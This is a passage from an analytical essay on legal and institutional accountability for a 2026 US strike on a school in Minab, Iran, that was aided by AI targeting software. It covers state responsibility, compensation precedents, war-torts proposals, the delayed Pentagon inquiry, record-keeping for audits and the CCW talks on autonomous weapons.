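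Tracing can fail when approvals are hurried. The officer who reviews 120 targets an hour leaves her name on every approval, so an auditor can easily connect each strike to a person. But in thirty seconds she cannot learn how old the record is or how often the software is wrong in that district, so she does not understand what she is approving. A superior may have set the pace while knowing the error rate and how little she could check. He would satisfy the tracing condition, and he is the better person to hold responsible. Tracing fails if neither he nor anyone else understood the system.

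The two conditions can fail separately. An analyst who knows the software's limits well may approve a target based on a false record that she had no means of checking. A hurried officer may approve a record that happens to be correct, and because nobody is killed by mistake, the army may not notice that its safeguard is missing.

Hepworth and colleagues criticise meaningful human control as too limiting for military use. They say it assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who micromanage them. They also note that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Their criticism applies to versions that require a person to direct each action, but much less to tracking and tracing, which a commander could satisfy by setting narrow limits for a weapon she understands and leaving it to operate.

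A greater difficulty is deciding which reasons the system must track. A commander has reason to destroy a launcher quickly, but a family nearby has reason to want her to wait. The law settles some of these conflicts and leaves others to judgement. Tracking is also a matter of degree, since no database is accurate to the minute. An army that adopted the account would have to decide how old a record may be before someone must check it again, and the limit should be stricter for a building beside a school than for a radar in the desert.

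## What states owe: investigation, compensation and new rules

A state can owe reparation for a mistaken strike even if every officer involved is innocent. In principle, the parents of a child who died in Minab can have a claim against the United States without showing which analyst left the record unchanged or what the approving officer believed. But they have almost nowhere to bring that claim, and the American government holds most of the evidence.

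### Responsibility without a guilty person

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that puts customary law into writing, completed its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its international obligations, whether or not anyone committed a crime. Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, as the state's own, and Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their orders. If a captain unlawfully attacks a town with a munition his colonel authorised only for the desert, his state is responsible.

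Article 4 applies even if a machine chose the target. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that the rule never depended on who or what performed the individual act. A state has more chance of avoiding responsibility when it works through others. If it supplies drones to a militia, the International Court of Justice holds it responsible for the militia's strikes only if it had "effective control" over the operation. In a 1986 case about Nicaragua, the court held that financing and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets, was not enough.

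Nayak and colleagues also propose a treaty rule that would make a state responsible for what its autonomous cyber weapons do, unless the state had kept a high degree of control and the weapon had acted outside its programmed limits. That exception would leave victims worse off than they are now. A state remains responsible when a soldier disobeys orders, and it is hard to see why a weapon exceeding its programming should be treated differently.

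A state in breach must stop any continuing wrongful conduct and make full reparation through restoration, compensation or an acknowledgement such as an apology. It may also have to guarantee that the breach will not happen again. Because a missile strike is over in seconds, these guarantees matter more after a mistaken attack than the duty to stop. If an outdated record led to an attack on a school, the state should check other records of the same age before using them.

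Additional Protocol I requires a party to a war to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The United States has not joined the protocol, but a nearly identical rule in the 1907 Hague Convention binds it.

### Whether a reasonable mistake is a breach

The Articles contain no general rule on whether a state must be at fault, because that depends on the obligation. For mistaken attacks, the obligation is distinction, which lawyers read in two ways. On the strict reading, a state breaches the rule whenever its forces aim at a building that is in fact civilian, whatever they believed. *When Intelligence Fails*, the Just Security analysis of Minab, takes roughly this view. On the lenient reading, the target is whatever the forces reasonably believe they are attacking, so an attacker who checks carefully and is still deceived does not breach the rule.

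The lenient reading fits better with the duty to take precautions. Requiring attackers to do only what is feasible would have little point if their state were still in breach whenever a feasible check failed to reveal the truth. The best argument for the strict reading is that whoever chooses to create a danger should bear the loss, even if they were careful. Many national laws make companies that use explosives pay for the damage on this basis.

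What is reasonable may also differ between a state and one of its officers. Suppose one agency's satellite images show a playground, but another agency's record still describes the site as a naval base. An officer who saw only the record may have acted sensibly, but her state had the correct information and did not get it to her. It is fair to judge an organisation by the combined knowledge of its employees, but an individual is not reckless because of what colleagues knew.

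A commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia decided a similar case in 2004. Eritrean aircraft had bombed the Ethiopian town of Mekele in June 1998, hitting a school and the surrounding neighbourhood and killing more than 50 civilians. The commission was not persuaded that Eritrea had aimed at civilians, but held it liable for not taking all feasible precautions. It also criticised how little Eritrea had done afterwards to find out what went wrong.

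The Minab case can be decided in the same way, without settling the dispute about distinction. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military clearly failed to take feasible precautions. Later reporting supports this. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date target intelligence for the sake of "expediency". If that is correct, the mistake was unreasonable and the United States owes reparation on either reading of distinction. But the sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has published nothing that confirms or contradicts their account.

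### What victims receive now

When states pay, they usually do so without admitting that they broke the law. After the Kunduz hospital bombing, the American military gave about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. It calls these condolence payments, and accepting one does not mean that a family has won a legal claim. A 2019 law allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on them, but only for recipients whom a local commander judged friendly to the United States. Few American commanders are in a position to judge whether parents who live beside an Iranian naval base are friendly.

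Iran obtained far more for Flight 655, the airliner that the Vincennes shot down after its crew mistook it for a fighter. Iran sued the United States at the ICJ in 1989, and the two governments settled in February 1996. The United States expressed deep regret but did not accept legal liability. It agreed to pay $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. The payment was part of a larger agreement that also settled unrelated banking claims.

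The relatives of a wage earner killed on Flight 655 received 50 times as much compensation as the relatives of a patient killed in Kunduz, although the Vincennes crew and the gunship crew had made comparable mistakes. Iran's government was willing to sue and had a court in which to do it, while the patients' families had neither a government willing to sue nor a court. Even so, the passengers' families waited almost eight years for compensation.

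The International Court of Justice probably cannot hear a case from Iran over Minab, because it has jurisdiction only if both states have consented. Iran based its 1989 case mainly on two treaties. The United States has since withdrawn from one, a 1955 friendship treaty, and the other, a convention on the safety of civil aviation, does not cover attacks on schools.

Relatives who sue on their own face state immunity, the rule that one country's courts may not try another country for its official acts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for atrocities its forces committed during the Second World War. Relatives have little more chance of suing the United States in American courts, since the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in foreign countries and claims over combat.

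Exceptions to immunity can also give victims a reason to deny that there was a mistake. Canadian law lets people sue countries that the government lists as sponsors of terrorism, and in 2021 relatives of six people who died on Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 used it to sue Iran in Ontario. To win, they had to show that the missile launch was an act of terrorism. The judge found that the launch was more likely than not intentional, and awarded 107 million Canadian dollars. Iran did not appear in court, and a Canadian government team had found no evidence that the launch was premeditated. If the operator did mistake the airliner for a missile, the relatives deserved compensation just as much, but under that law they would have received none.

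### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which a court can order payment without convicting anyone. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) proposed an international equivalent for autonomous weapons. It would cover events that look like war crimes, such as the sinking of a cruise ship or the destruction of a village, but in which no person acted intentionally or recklessly. She argues that nobody can or should be convicted without wilful action. The state that used the weapon would have to pay instead.

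For unlawful attacks, this adds only a way for victims to collect compensation, because the state is already responsible under the 2001 Articles. Present law on state responsibility mostly concerns what one government owes another, and a government can give up its citizens' claims in exchange for something else.

A later article with the same main title, *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), goes further by proposing that states pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones. It argues that no one is currently liable for lawful, unintended harm, however terrible. Reisman (2013), an international lawyer at Yale, had also questioned why lawfully killing a foreign civilian should create no duty to provide a remedy. Under Crootof's proposal, victims' compensation would no longer depend on whether a reasonable mistake is a breach.

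Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, would also make payment depend much less on secret files. Relatives suing for negligence need to know what the officers saw and which checks they skipped. Under strict liability, they need only prove the harm and whose missile caused it. Journalists and the United Nations mission established both for Minab without help from the Pentagon.

The proposal would also change how much money a state saves by preventing mistakes. If comparing each target with a recent image cost $100 in staff time, doing so for all 13,500 American strikes in Iran would cost $1.35 million. The Minab strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Payments for the children would total $738,000 at the Kunduz rate, less than the cost of the checks,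 and $18.45 million at the Flight 655 rate for people without wages. An army should not compare these sums to decide whether to look for a school, but money does affect how many analysts it employs.

If payment replaces prosecution, a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost and carry on as before. Crootof intends war torts and war crimes to overlap, as civil and criminal law do within a country, where a drunk driver can be both sued and jailed. A government could still offer money hoping that calls for a trial will fade, so the scheme would need a rule that payment does not end an investigation.

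Paying for lawful harm is harder to defend. A country resisting an invasion would owe money for civilians killed in attacks that the law permits, and it would owe more if the enemy hid among civilians. Reisman's discussion of "elective" conflicts suggests a possible compromise in which states that choose to fight pay more than states that are attacked. But most states at war claim to be defending themselves, so somebody would have to decide which of them were right.

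The greatest obstacle is getting states to agree to all this. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, works through the choices treaty drafters would face, including how serious the harm must be, which standard of liability should apply and what defences a state could raise. She notes that states now create a separate claims commission for each crisis, such as the one proposed for Ukraine. These commissions help victims who have political support, and a permanent system would help those who don't. But the states that carry out the most strikes have the least reason to join, because they would pay the most.

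It would be sensible to limit the first treaty to unlawful harm, because states would be promising to pay only what they already owe. When forces hit a school or hospital that was not in military use, courts could presume that they failed to take precautions, and let the state rebut this by producing its records.

### The inquiry into the Minab strike

States have a duty to investigate possible war crimes by their own forces. An army cannot refuse to investigate on the grounds that it sees no sign of intent, because finding out what people knew is part of the investigation. The 2019 guidelines from the ICRC and the Geneva Academy call for independent, impartial, thorough and prompt investigations that are as open as security permits. The American inquiry into Minab began well by these standards.

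| When (2026) | What happened, according to press reports |
|---|---|
| First week of March | Two quick damage assessments support reports that the strike was American |
| 11 March | The New York Times reports a preliminary finding of American responsibility |
| March | A general from outside Central Command starts an independent investigation, with interviews of those involved |
| April | Central Command receives the findings |
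| June | The investigation is in its "final stages" |
| Early July | Nobody has ordered the fuller intelligence review that normally follows |
| October | Hegseth's advisers tell staff that the report will not appear before the midterm elections |

Appointing a general from another command gave the inquiry some independence. But the findings went to Central Command, which had carried out the attack. Its leaders then "locked down" the interviews so that only a few officers could read them. According to The Jerusalem Post, commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used that information. If other target records had the same flaw, this secrecy increased the risk of another mistake.

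The missing intelligence review is also a serious weakness. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, would have examined all the satellite images and other intelligence about the site. One CNN source said the review was omitted because it could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when an agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities and the agency's director was later fired. Both explanations could be true. The outdated record was the agency's own, which was also a good reason for someone else to lead the review.

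KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported in June that the investigation was nearly finished. An official said part of the delay arose because the mistakes went back years and needed further examination. That could justify some months of extra work, but it does not explain why the report should wait for an election when officials said in October that it had been all but complete for several months. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. The midterms took place on 3 November, and no release of the report was publicly known by early December.

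The military can inform relatives without publishing a report. On 1 March, a day after Minab, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that a general briefed at least three of the soldiers' families in mid-November, for about three hours. Some relatives complained that nobody had been held accountable. The Army has not made its report on that attack public either, but the families in Minab have had nothing comparable to the briefing.

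By mid-October, Congress had not yet required the Pentagon to hand over the Minab report. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the committee the report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft would seek to compel its release, along with reports on other cases of civilian harm. Negotiators were still combining the two bills. Under the House clause, the Pentagon could delay the deadline by saying that the investigation is continuing, which a fixed date would prevent. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October to demand answers about civilian deaths in Iran.

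To be thorough, investigators should ask whether the civilian-protection staff Hegseth cut would have caught the error, yet his own advisers are deciding when to release a report that may contain criticism of his decision. Civilian-protection offices also help assess reports of civilian harm after a strike, so the cuts may have weakened the military's ability to learn from Minab. Central Command says it is working to reduce civilian harm, and in October it held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and foreign allies.

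Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, wants Congress to act sooner after a strike like this. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system involved would be suspended from comparable missions, an independent review would examine the data and the approvals, and the Pentagon would have to explain the system's role in public. An automatic suspension could backfire if the fault lay in a database and the software was the best tool for finding other bad entries. Suspending whatever the early evidence pointed to would be better. At Minab, that would have meant suspending strikes on every target based on a record of similar age, and the Pentagon knew enough within two weeks to do this.

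### Records an investigator needs

Investigators concluded that overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images had contributed to the strike, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by The Straits Times. Outsiders cannot test that conclusion without knowing what the software did and how people used its output. An investigator examining any strike supported by software would need at least the following:

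| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The images, reports and database entries that the software used | Whether correct information was available to it |
| The date of each item, and of the last check on it | Whether the information was stale |
| The model version, its score and the threshold | Whether the software was uncertain, and who accepted that uncertainty |
| A copy of what appeared on the screen | Whether an officer could have seen the age or the score |
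| The name and role of each person who approved | Who had the authority to refuse |
| The time of each step | How long anybody had to look |

Times and dates would settle several questions about Minab. Suppose a log showed that an officer approved the school's record thirty seconds after opening it and never opened an image. The next question would be who had set that pace. If the log showed that she had looked at a recent image for four minutes, she would have more to explain.

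An army also has to keep the version of the model it used. Developers update image-recognition software often, and a newer version may score the same photograph differently, so investigators who have only the new version cannot tell whether the old one made a mistake. They also need a record of the targets that officers rejected, because a list of approvals doesn't show whether the officers ever said no.

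Keeping these files would take little storage. If each strike took up a gigabyte, the records of all 13,500 American strikes in Iran would fit on one large hard drive. The real deterrent is that the records could incriminate the people who are supposed to keep them. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which concerned mines, the International Court of Justice accepted that a court may draw inferences more freely when one state controls the evidence. If judges treated a missing log as evidence against the state, armies would have a reason to keep logs.

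It also matters who may read the records. Nayak and colleagues' scoring scheme for cyber weapons gives full marks for auditing only if a body outside the unit that used the weapon can review the log. Governments will not hand targeting files to the public or to an enemy, but an inspector with a security clearance could read them and publish a summary. This would be a considerable improvement on Minab, where even officers in the same war could not see the interviews.

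### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the conference extended these discussions by two years, despite appeals from the United Nations and many governments to start negotiating binding rules.

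Under the new mandate, a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". The experts can do much the same drafting under either word, but a government that opposes a treaty can now say that it never agreed to negotiate one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

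The experts start from a text that their group, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), adopted by consensus on 4 September. The accountability section of an earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States "must" operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, ensure that individuals are accountable, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have violated the law of war. They "should" also provide understandable displays, clear instructions and training.

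The duty to investigate would not have changed much at Minab, where the United States did open an internal investigation. The 2025 text does not mention compensation, set a deadline, require a state to publish its findings or specify which records to keep. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praises a later draft's clause on traceability and explainability. That clause could fill the gap on records if states interpret it as a duty to keep logs.

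The ICRC also wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, as earlier drafts did. It gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank does not change in that way, so this limit would prevent many mistakes caused by outdated information. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

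Even a strong version of this text might not apply to a strike like Minab, because it covers only autonomous weapons, not decision-support software such as Maven. The House defence bill is broader in this respect, since it would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that influence target development and recommend attacks.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, reported that 42 states were ready in September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and by August 2026 it put the number at more than 70.

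The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records the positions governments took at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia argued that humanitarian law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to keep control of them. Austria replied that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way, and complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions from the text. Britain and China welcomed the report and wanted the work to stay within the convention, but neither called for a binding treaty in those statements.

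According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepted the text only on the understanding that it creates no new obligations and is not a step towards a treaty. Türkiye also said that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. A government has good reasons to keep these from its rivals, but if it also withholds them from investigators, nobody outside its armed forces can find out why a model classified a bus as a troop carrier.

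Existing law applies, as Russia argues, but it sets no limit on how old a record may be, no period for keeping logs and no deadline for publishing a report. The handling of Minab has been weakest on these points. A treaty could settle them without changing what soldiers may attack.

The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a protocol in 2028. If that happens, supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, more than enough to begin. The United States, Russia and Israel joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of a new one, although other countries could still influence them by refusing to buy or host such weapons.
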